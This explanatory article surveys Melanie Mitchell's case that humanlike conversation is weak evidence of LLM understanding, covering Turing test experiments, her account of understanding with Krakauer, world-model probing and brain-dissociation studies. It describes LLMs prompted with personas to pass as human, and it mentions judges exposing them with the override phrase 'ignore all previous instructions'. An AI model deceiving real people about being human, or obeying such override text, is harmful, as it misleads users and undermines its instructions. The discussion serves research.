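# Melanie Mitchell on why passing the Turing test does not show that a language model understands

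## What is the Turing test, and have language models passed it?

Chatbots now converse well enough that people often take them for human, and researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that humanlike conversation is not conclusive evidence that the language models behind chatbots understand what they write or are close to general intelligence.

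A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to converse, follow instructions or reason. Mitchell's argument about LLMs draws mainly on two texts. The first is a 2023 paper on what understanding is, which she wrote with David Krakauer, a colleague at the institute. The second is a 2024 essay in *Science*, "The Turing Test and Our Shifting Conceptions of Intelligence", which discusses the Turing test, the best-known proposal for judging a machine by its conversation.

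### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 and called it the imitation game. A judge in a separate room questions a human and a machine, knowing them only as X and Y, and then has to say which is which. The machine's role is to mislead the judge, and the human's is to help the judge answer correctly. Turing adapted the idea from a parlour game in which the judge tries to tell a man from a woman.

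Turing meant the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts. Nobody has to define thinking in order to run the game and count the results. And if judges cannot tell the two players apart, Turing reasoned, they have no grounds for calling the human intelligent and the machine not. (Mitchell's quarrel is with that last step.)

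In the 1950 paper, Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. In other words, the machine would fool the judge at least 30% of the time. Later writers and contest organisers often treated the five minutes and the 30% as rules of the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the length of the conversation and the error rate are adjustable, and Turing fixed them only for his forecast. He did not specify whether the judges should be laypeople or experts.

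So whether a machine has passed depends on the test's length, judges and pass mark. The number of players also matters a good deal. Many experimenters use a simpler two-player test, in which the judge talks to a single partner and says "human" or "machine". This version is easier to run, and the result does not depend on how humanlike a third person is, but the judge has nobody to compare the machine to.

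### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Long before LLMs, simple programs showed how much the result of a Turing test depends on the judge. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a chatbot that picks out keywords in what the user types and inserts them into ready-made replies. Users still credited it with human qualities. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to attribute understanding to a machine that produces humanlike language. This effect makes any pass ambiguous, because a machine can do well through its own skill or because its judges are credulous.

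The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest that ran from the early 1990s until 2019, and no entrant won its award for being indistinguishable from a human. Some early rules made the test easier for the programs. Contestants could choose a single topic of conversation, and a judge might get only two or three minutes of questioning. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fairly unsubtle questions easily exposed the programs in transcripts from the contest's first decade, though one program, PC Therapist, fooled half its judges in 1991.

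Eugene Goostman, a chatbot, got much more attention. Its programmers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor grammar and the gaps in its knowledge. At a 2014 event, 10 of 30 judges took it for human after five-minute conversations. Because this 33% exceeded a threshold of 30%, some claimed that a machine had passed the Turing test. Two years earlier, the same chatbot had convinced 29% of judges at another contest. A sample of 30 judges is too small to show whether the true rate was above 30%. If the judges were independent, a score of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 51%.

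### Two players, five minutes

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who began this work as cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have since run a series of much larger tests. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they opened a two-player game to the public online. With the best prompt they tried, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real humans and 22% for ELIZA.

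Jones and Bergen (2024) later ran a controlled version, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a site that pays participants in research, and assigned one group to play the human and four groups to judge. Each judge talked with one partner for five minutes. Judges decided their partner was human in 67% of games with a real human, 54% with GPT-4, 50% with the older GPT-3.5 and 22% with ELIZA. Mitchell's essay discusses this result.

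Whether GPT-4 passed depends on the standard. Jones and Bergen regard Turing's 30% as arbitrary and prefer 50%, the score at which judges identify the machine no better than chance. GPT-4's 54% is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, but it is significantly below the 67% that humans scored, so GPT-4 failed by the standard of doing as well as a person. Judges will also perform at chance if the experiment is badly designed or too small, so ELIZA was included as a check. Judges did identify ELIZA as a machine, which showed that the experiment could detect a machine that was poor enough.

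GPT-4 was prompted to act as a terse young person who used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and did not take the game very seriously. This persona was well chosen, because 43% of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such experiments show only that developers can optimise an AI for a very simple version of the test, which humans themselves do badly at. The objection is a strong one for the two-player results, because a judge who meets one stranger at a time doesn't know how many of the strangers are machines, and may end up calling nearly everyone human or nearly everyone a machine.

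### Three players

Turing's original format removes that problem, since the judge knows that exactly one of the two partners is human. It had also seemed much harder for machines. In two earlier three-player tests with older LLMs, judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen's own three-player study first appeared in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer experiment.

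The participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. Each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human. The judge had up to five minutes to question a human and a machine in side-by-side chat windows, then decided which was the human. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

The machines were ELIZA and three LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. All three LLMs played with a minimal prompt, which told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. The prompt also included background such as recent news. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also played with a persona prompt, which added instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which judges chose the machine as the human.

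| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the people it played against when it used a persona, but without one it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

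Jones and Bergen think the persona should not count much against the pass, because every program needs instructions of some kind, and an LLM with no prompt would fail simply by admitting what it is. That seems right about the pass itself, but some of the credit belongs to the researchers, who had tried five prompts and seven LLMs beforehand and kept the best. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what appearing humanlike takes.

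The 73% score is also awkward because, if passing means that judges cannot tell human from machine, the ideal score is 50%. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* makes this point about machines that "outperform" people. A judge who knew the pattern could reverse every verdict and be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that two real people would not split the verdicts evenly either, since some people come across as more human than others. On their account, the judge compares each partner with a mental picture of how humans and AI systems behave, and a machine can match the picture of a human better than a person does. Some of ELIZA's wins fit this account, since judges chose it because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

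Few judges asked the kind of question Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The judges who did best typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing an LLM, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions, but not many judges tried either approach.

Five minutes may be too short to detect a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and conversations fixed at fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. The median conversation had 22 messages. Judges chose GPT-5 over the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, both with the persona, and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa and ELIZA each did roughly ten percentage points worse than they had with Prolific workers at five minutes, so the extra time may have helped the judges somewhat. But the judges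 still did no better than chance against either LLM.

### Other judges and other channels

These results measure what lay judges can detect, which is less than what the transcripts contain. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute study. The human judges had been right about 55% of these pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses statistical patterns in the wording, about 89%. The LLM judges did much worse when the machine had a persona. Opus fell to 59% and the human judges to 40%, while GPTZero held steady. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because the best AI judges came out later than the models they were judging and may have seen text from those models in training. Still, the conversations plainly differed in ways that a better-equipped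 judge could detect. Longer conversations were not simply easier to classify, for people or for software.

Early evidence suggests that speech is harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a preliminary Turing test of systems that take in and produce speech, human evaluators classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges. It covered conversation and tasks such as captioning images and estimating colours, and it describes the gap between humans and machines as narrowing.

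### The test that no machine has passed

In the *Science* essay, Mitchell remarked that no machine had passed a three-player test with expert judges and longer conversations. Her remark has been partly out of date since 2025, as LLMs have now passed three-player tests with lay judges in conversations of five and fifteen minutes. In May 2026, Jones and Bergen still listed tests with specialists in AI or psychology, and tests lasting an hour or more, as future work.

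It is hard to guess how well experts would do. In the 2023 online game, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about LLMs, or had played more rounds, were better at spotting them. In the later experiments, knowledge of LLMs gave no consistent benefit. But those participants rated their own knowledge, and someone can read about chatbots without knowing where they fail. The success of the odd tricks, and of GPTZero, suggests that there are differences that a trained judge could use.

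The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a much stricter test by the end of 2029, with $20,000 at stake. Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview three humans and one computer by text for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member picks the judges. They don't have to be experts, though two hours is long enough for a lay judge to try many approaches.

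When the chatbot Goostman made the news in 2014, Kurzweil did not claim the money. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it, and expected many dubious claims before a program really passed. The bet is still open. Barnett (2020) posed the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, using the wager's rules, and forecasters have put the chance at 85%. Under those rules, Kurzweil can call a session before the deadline if he finds the money to run it.

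## What do Mitchell and Krakauer mean by understanding?

A judge in a Turing test decides only whether a partner seems human. Concluding that the partner understands requires an account of what understanding is, and Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) offer one in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, published in *PNAS*. The paper mostly surveys a dispute among AI researchers. It does not discuss the Turing test, but its account gives a standard for judging whether a pass shows understanding.

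### The two camps

Before LLMs, AI researchers broadly agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. Face-recognition software could match a face without understanding that faces are parts of bodies or what role a smile plays in a conversation. Such systems also made strange errors when conditions changed, which researchers took as a sign that understanding was missing.

LLMs ended this agreement. Researchers who credit them with understanding point mainly to performance. The models write fluently and improved steadily as developers made them larger. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion adjustable weights, often matched or beat people on standard tests of language understanding. There is also a theoretical argument that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. If that is right, a system could learn a good deal of meaning from text alone.

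The other camp replies that predicting words teaches a model the form of language without the meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate this with the word "tickle", which an LLM can use although it has never felt a tickle. On this view, understanding the word means connecting it to a sensation, but an LLM can connect it only to other words. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it were trained until "the heat death of the universe". Critics in this camp attribute the impression that LLMs understand to the ELIZA effect and to poor intuitions about what statistics can produce at the scale of these models.

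The two camps are partly arguing about different things, because one focuses on what the models do and the other on what they lack. A better test score will therefore not persuade someone who thinks that understanding a word requires sensory experience.

Mitchell and Krakauer cite a mid-2022 survey, conducted a few months before ChatGPT came out, to show how divided the field was. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked language researchers whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in "some non-trivial sense". 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer give the sample as 480 people, the number who completed the survey, but the percentages cover only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues.

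The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other kinds of data. Agreement was also much higher in the United States (61%) than in Europe (31%), and Americans were heavily overrepresented, so a more balanced sample might have leaned towards "no". Only 36% thought that text-only benchmarks could measure understanding, even in principle. Some researchers evidently believed that a model could learn to understand from text but that nobody could confirm it through text. If they are right, a typed conversation cannot settle whether a model understands.

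### Concepts and causes

Mitchell and Krakauer admit that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition. They propose that it rests on concepts, by which they mean internal mental models of categories, situations and events, and of one's own self and inner state. These models include knowledge of what causes what.

Mitchell's newsletter post *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) gives an example of why causes matter. Researchers trained a neural network to classify photos of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and later noticed that it was more likely to answer "malignant" when the photo contained a ruler. In the training photos, rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions. The correlation was real and worked well on photos from the same collection. But anyone who knows what a ruler is for knows that putting one next to a harmless mole does not make the mole dangerous,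 and would not be misled by new photos in which every lesion had a ruler beside it.

According to Mitchell and Krakauer, causal models of this kind let people make robust predictions, generalise to new cases and draw analogies. People can also reason about what would have happened if something had been different, test hypotheses by intervening in the world, and explain what they know to others. A correlation can also support prediction while circumstances stay the same, but it is a poor guide to what happens when somebody changes them. In early 2023, Mitchell and Krakauer thought LLMs, however fluent, lacked these abilities apart from "limited sparks".

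They compare the growth of human understanding to the history of astronomy. Ptolemy tracked the planets with complicated circles upon circles (epicycles), Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the motion by gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer say humanlike understanding needs little data and only simple models, and comes with clear causal dependencies and a strong intuition for mechanism.

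Cognitive scientists disagree about how far concepts are innate and how far they depend on the body, language and culture. Mitchell and Krakauer take no side, which makes their account easier to accept but leaves it unclear what exactly one would have to find inside a machine to show that it understands.

### Felons, voting and the word "not"

A system can score well on a test of understanding by using a shortcut, a pattern in the test items that gives right answers without requiring understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, a language model from 2018, and a benchmark called the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item gives a short argument and two statements, and the task is to choose the statement that fits the argument. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship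 for life. The choices are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". The first fits because it makes the car thief a felon, which connects the reason to the claim.

Niven and Kao (2019) reported in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* that BERT's best run got 77% of the test items right, against 80% for people with no training in the task. This surprised them, because the items seem to need knowledge of the world that nobody had given BERT. They found that many answers could be guessed from the wording of the statements. In 64% of items, the word "not" appeared in only one of the two statements, and that statement was the right one 61% of the time. Choosing the statement with "not" gives the wrong answer in the item about felons, but it does better than chance over the whole dataset. "Not" was the strongest of many such cue words.

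Niven and Kao then removed the arguments and trained BERT on the statements alone. This left no argument for a statement to fit, but BERT's best run still scored 71%.

They also built a version of the test in which the cues were useless. For each item, they added a copy with the claim reversed, so that the other statement became correct. In one original item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, because people can choose not to use it, and the correct statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. If the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct statement is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every cue word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average fell to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

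This result about BERT is old and is not evidence about the models of 2026, but Mitchell and Krakauer draw a broader lesson from it. They argue that LLMs can store far more correlations than any person would notice, so a test that works for people may not work for LLMs. Every such test, they suggest, may contain patterns that allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. This last claim has less support than the BERT example, where Niven and Kao identified particular cues and the score collapsed once they were removed. Any score on any test could depend on a hidden cue. That possibility justifies running controls like theirs, but not dismissing a result that has survived them.

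### What the paper leaves open

Mitchell and Krakauer finish with three questions. One is whether talking about understanding in LLMs is a category error, meaning that LLMs are not the kind of thing that can understand. Some researchers hold a view like this and compare LLMs to libraries or encyclopedias.

Mitchell returned to the comparison in the TLS (2025), in a review of *These Strange New Minds* by the cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield. She contrasts researchers who see LLMs as something like individual minds with those who see them as "cultural technologies", systems that, like libraries and the internet, organise information and give people access to it. She writes that it would be strange to claim that the Library of Congress knows more than any living person or understands its own books. Summerfield prefers a "duck test", under which a system that behaves as though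 it thinks probably does think. Mitchell answers that fluent language easily misleads people, and that today's LLMs arguably lack a sense of self, motivations and memory of their own experiences.

The choice of label has practical consequences. For example, a mind that reads a book does not infringe copyright, but a library that hosts illegal copies does. As an argument about understanding, the comparison with libraries is incomplete, because an LLM, unlike a library, can write a new answer to a new question. Calling LLMs a cultural technology explains where their material comes from, but not how they process it.

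In the review, Mitchell complains that Summerfield conflates two debates, one about whether any machine could think in principle and one about whether today's LLMs do. Someone can doubt that today's LLMs think without denying that a machine could, and Mitchell does not say there that machines could never understand.

Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether LLMs, even without physical experience, form something like human concepts, and whether larger models form better ones. Experiments could partly answer these questions.

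Even if language models don't understand as humans do, correlations on a vast scale might give them abilities equivalent to human understanding, or even abilities that humans cannot have. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would then still make sense to call the correlations "spurious" and the solutions "shortcuts". They mention AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as systems that seem to have a kind of "alien" intuition in their fields. They suggest that AI may already have produced new modes of understanding, which are better suited than ours to problems with enormous amounts of data but worse suited to problems where data are scarce and causes matter.

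Mitchell and Krakauer leave this question open, which matters when people cite their paper against LLMs. They claim that the LLMs of early 2023 lacked *humanlike* understanding, but not that those models had no understanding at all.

### Does the definition favour humans?

Part of Mitchell and Krakauer's description of humanlike understanding lists abilities, such as generalising and reasoning about counterfactuals. The rest describes how people acquire those abilities, using little data and simple models. A machine that had all the abilities but relied on a trillion stored patterns would not fit the second part of the description. If "understanding" meant the same thing as "humanlike understanding", such a machine would by definition not understand.

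Mitchell herself gives this objection some support. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she guesses that limited working memory, processing speed and energy force people to form abstract models. If so, simplicity may be a consequence of having a small brain and need not be part of understanding. It still matters, because simple causal models tend to carry over to new situations. But then the test is whether a system copes with new situations, and researchers can check that without deciding beforehand how it must do so.

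Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) give a more radical reply in *Large Language Models*, and count Mitchell and Krakauer among the critics they are answering. They argue that people who deny LLMs "real" understanding seldom explain what it is, and that nobody can observe it in other humans either. For example, when we see someone running towards a bus stop, we suppose that they want to catch the bus and expect them to wave at the driver. Attributing a mental state is useful because it lets us predict behaviour without knowing anything about neurons. In the same way, it can be sensible to treat an LLM as knowing or expecting something if this helps us work with it. Van Dijk and colleagues accept that scientists may want more from a theory than everyday usefulness, such as a good fit with what they know about brains.

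The first complaint is less of a problem for Mitchell and Krakauer than for some other critics, because they do give an account of understanding, and most of the abilities in it show up in behaviour. Anyone who adopts the pragmatic standard also has to look for shortcuts, as the sceptics do, because attributing understanding is useful only where it predicts what the system will do next, including on unfamiliar problems. Someone who credited BERT with understanding arguments because it scored 77% would have expected it to do about as well when the claims were reversed, and would have been badly wrong.

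### Looking inside the networks

Researchers can also examine a network directly for something like concepts. They usually ask whether it contains a "world model", which *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes as a compressed model that captures the causal structure of some aspect of the world and can be run as a simulation.

Mitchell ranks such models by strength, following Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT. The weakest is a table of memorised answers. A map of the solar system is better because it shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell thinks that LLMs may have models like maps, and perhaps like orreries when they keep track of who is doing what in a story, but she knows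 of little evidence for anything like a causal simulator.

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same general type as an LLM on 20 million simulated games. The network received only lists of moves, such as E3, D3, C5, with no information about a board or players, and learned to produce legal moves almost perfectly. Li and colleagues then trained "probes", separate classifiers that predict what is on each square from the network's internal activity. Simple linear probes did badly, while more powerful ones were right about 98% of the time. Mitchell was unimpressed because a probe that powerful might itself have computed the state of the board from an encoded list of the moves.

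Mitchell changed her mind when Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, and his collaborators got linear probes to work. They labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and accuracy rose to 99.5%. When they altered the activity that encoded the board, the network's predictions of legal moves changed accordingly, so the network was using that information. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the finding and failed.

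The Othello work is strong evidence that a system trained only to predict the next item can build an internal record of the situation behind the items. This weakens the argument that LLMs cannot have models of the world because they only predict words. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, relies on the Othello work in *Does AI Understand the World*, where he concludes that LLMs understand the world to some extent. He also grants that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding.

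What kind of model the network has is less clear. In 2024, students in a training programme that Nanda had set up found a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. One unit in the network, for instance, activated only when a player had just moved to A4 and squares B4 and C4 were occupied. Some of the rules contradicted each other, yet together they nearly always gave the right board. Mitchell compares the rules to Ptolemy's epicycles because they are accurate but cumbersome, and would not easily transfer to a ten-by-ten board. In her two posts of February 2025, she concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in LLMs. She also thought that people, too, probably use a mixture of models and heuristics.

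The Othello network is not an LLM and learned one game from one kind of data, so neither the tidy board nor the untidy rules show what a model trained on much of the internet contains. Later work has not settled this. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that researchers looking for a coherent world model in LLMs tended to find scattered fragments, although a model with trillions of weights can hold enough of them to be very capable. In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff tested LLMs on pulley systems, a standard subject in research on human mental models. The LLMs were fairly good at telling working systems from jumbled ones, but did little better than guessing when the alternative was a connected system that transferred no force. This looks like partial knowledge at best, because the second comparison depends more directly on how a pulley system works.

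Part of the difficulty is that researchers mean different things by "world model". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes a formal definition and observes that the dispute is often about whether a network that does well on a test will also do well on kinds of cases the test didn't include.

### Mitchell's position in 2026

In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Mitchell said that making sense of the world and dealing with novelty requires analogy and one or more world models, and that she did not think LLMs had this capacity yet. She did not consider humans perfectly general thinkers either. In her view, people are good at certain things and owe their generality more to living among others than to individual intelligence.

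In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence*, an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, Mitchell acknowledges that it is difficult to define the transfer of knowledge to a new area for models trained on such broad data. She also accepts that combining existing ideas in mathematics counts as creative. So her claim about novelty cannot mean that LLMs never produce anything new, and it needs a clearer account of which new situations they should fail to handle.

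Mitchell told Riley that she was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body. She thinks a body certainly makes learning more efficient, which is a much weaker claim than saying a system without a body could never understand what a tickle is.

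## Why does Mitchell think humanlike conversation is weak evidence?

A judge in a Turing test cannot observe concepts or causal models, and has to infer understanding from what the machine writes. Mitchell's 2024 essay in *Science* questions that inference. The essay is informal, but its argument has four premises:

1. The Turing test rewards a machine for fooling people, which is different from rewarding it for intelligence.
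2. People readily attribute minds to anything that produces fluent language, as ELIZA's users did.
3. Machines have mastered other tasks that experts once thought required general intelligence, and did so without having it.
4. In the human brain, the networks for language are largely separate from the networks for reasoning.

Mitchell concludes that sounding fluent is "not conclusive proof of general intelligence".

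Chess is the main example for the third premise. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would have got to the heart of human thought. Douglas Hofstadter, who later supervised Mitchell's doctorate, predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing except play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through vast numbers of positions.

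So experts can be badly wrong about what a task requires. They may be right about conversation, though, because it is a much broader task than chess. Turing chose it partly because a judge can bring up almost any subject. But most judges in Jones and Bergen's three-player study made small talk, which is much narrower.

### How much a pass should count

Mitchell's premises do not support the stronger claims that passing the Turing test is no evidence of understanding at all, or that LLMs do not understand, though both are easy to confuse with her conclusion.

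Passing the test is weaker evidence of understanding when systems without understanding pass more often. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a system either understands or doesn't, that 100 out of 200 systems understand, and that 90% of those pass. If 1% of the other 100 also pass, then 90 of the 91 passing systems have understanding, so a system that passes has about a 99% chance of understanding. If 60% of the other 100 pass, the chance is only 90 in 150, or 60%.

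Mitchell's examples are reasons to think that systems without understanding often pass the Turing test. A pass would be worthless only if they passed as often as systems that understand, at a rate of 90%, and her examples don't show that. A pass would count against understanding only if systems that lack it passed *more* often than systems that have it. Concluding that LLMs do not understand requires other evidence, such as failures on reasoning tasks.

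The starting odds matter too. Someone who thinks an LLM has a 10% chance of understanding should raise that estimate to about 91% after a pass if the false-pass rate is 1%, but only to about 14% if the rate is 60%.

Nobody knows the real rates. Hardly anyone thinks ELIZA understands language, and it fell well short of passing in the three-player study, but it is a very crude program. The 90% figure is also doubtful, because GPT-4.5 did far better with a persona than without one, and the persona presumably did not change how much it understood.

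### Fluency and reasoning in the brain

The fourth premise rests on work by Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues. They find a person's language network by scanning the brain while the person reads sentences and then lists of made-up words, and looking for regions that respond more to the sentences. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that this network responds to speech and writing but not to arithmetic, music or reasoning. Studies of brain damage support this, since some patients who have lost most of their grammar can still do arithmetic with nested brackets.

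These patients show that people can reason with very little language, but Mitchell's argument depends on the reverse, that fluent language is possible with very little reasoning. A more relevant finding is that the language network responds as strongly to well-formed nonsense, such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park. Casto and colleagues infer that the network by itself provides only a shallow understanding drawn from how people use words. They propose, as a hypothesis to test, that deep understanding requires other brain regions, which build models of minds, objects and places. They also suggest that shallow understanding may be enough for exchanging pleasantries with a receptionist, which is close to what most Turing test judges ask of a machine.

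Fedorenko also helped develop a distinction between two kinds of linguistic competence. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, defines formal competence as knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, and functional competence as the ability to use language in real situations. The paper calls it a fallacy to assume that whoever is good at language must be good at thinking. It also rejects the assumption that a model that reasons badly cannot have mastered language.

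Conversation requires both grammatical competence and functional abilities, such as keeping track of a story and working out what the other person wants. A long and demanding conversation is therefore better evidence of thought than a page of grammatical prose.

The brain research is disputed. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that some critics think it relies too heavily on brain scans, and others reject the separation of formal from functional language use. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate networks in adults do not show that language and thought develop separately. If they develop together, fluency may be a good sign of thought in a person but still a poor one in a machine.

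### Does the finding carry over to LLMs?

A fact about human brains cannot by itself show how an LLM is organised, so since 2025 several groups have looked for a similar division inside LLMs. Many search for "circuits", small parts of a network that are enough to perform a particular task.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five LLMs. The formal circuits overlapped little with the functional ones, but they also overlapped little with each other, so there was no sign of a single language network like the one in the brain. The researchers did find a division when they used the circuit for one task to perform another, with formal circuits doing better on other formal tasks than on functional ones.

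In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a clearer division using 46 tasks and six larger models. The tasks covered language and three kinds of reasoning: formal, physical and social. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and identified the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to getting the answer right. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

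The team then disrupted the neurons for one task and measured accuracy on the others. It fell by 25.9% on tasks in the same domain but only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. When they disrupted the neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This directly shows that an LLM's reasoning can break down while its prose stays fluent.

Smaller models show something similar for arithmetic. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found that the circuits for a calculation stayed much the same whether the problem used numerals or words. The circuits changed when the model had to spell out the same expression without calculating it. The models even used different circuits to work out the structure of an arithmetic expression and the structure of a sentence.

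Language models can also become fluent before they develop other abilities. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* describes a model that began to write well-formed prose after training on between 5 and 13 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), without a matching change in its scores in mathematics and common sense. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had considerable mastery of grammar, but Han and colleagues found that it did no better than chance on their reasoning tasks.

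These results support Mitchell's premise, but they also count against the view that LLMs have only language. The six larger models averaged between 81% and 85% in every domain and had largely separate neurons for the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 showed only the broad split between language and everything else. The newer models have something that GPT-2 lacked, though these experiments do not measure how well it works on unfamiliar problems.

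### Judging people by their behaviour

Turing's defenders can reply, much as van Dijk and colleagues do, that we also judge other people by their behaviour, so it would be unfair to deny a machine the same credit just because it is made of something else. Mitchell's essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called Turing's proposal "a plea against meat chauvinism".

The philosopher Tim Maudlin answers this argument in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. When we judge another person, we also have the evidence that they have a human brain. Maudlin compares this to recognising fruit. A quick look is enough in a grocery store, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. He does not object to silicon itself, since he would be readier to credit a silicon-based alien that had evolved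 than a computer that engineers had built. In terms of the calculation above, the false-pass rate is close to zero for humans and may be much higher for systems trained on human writing.

Maudlin also uses an old thought experiment, a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test without being intelligent. The table would be impossibly large, but it shows that behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, and Mitchell's conclusion requires only that. Maudlin adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the visible universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

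Another defence is that Turing never meant anyone to run the test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that he used the imitation game to illustrate an argument, and that AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never considered running practical tests. That may be right about Turing, but people now run the tests and draw conclusions from the results, and Mitchell's argument applies to those conclusions.

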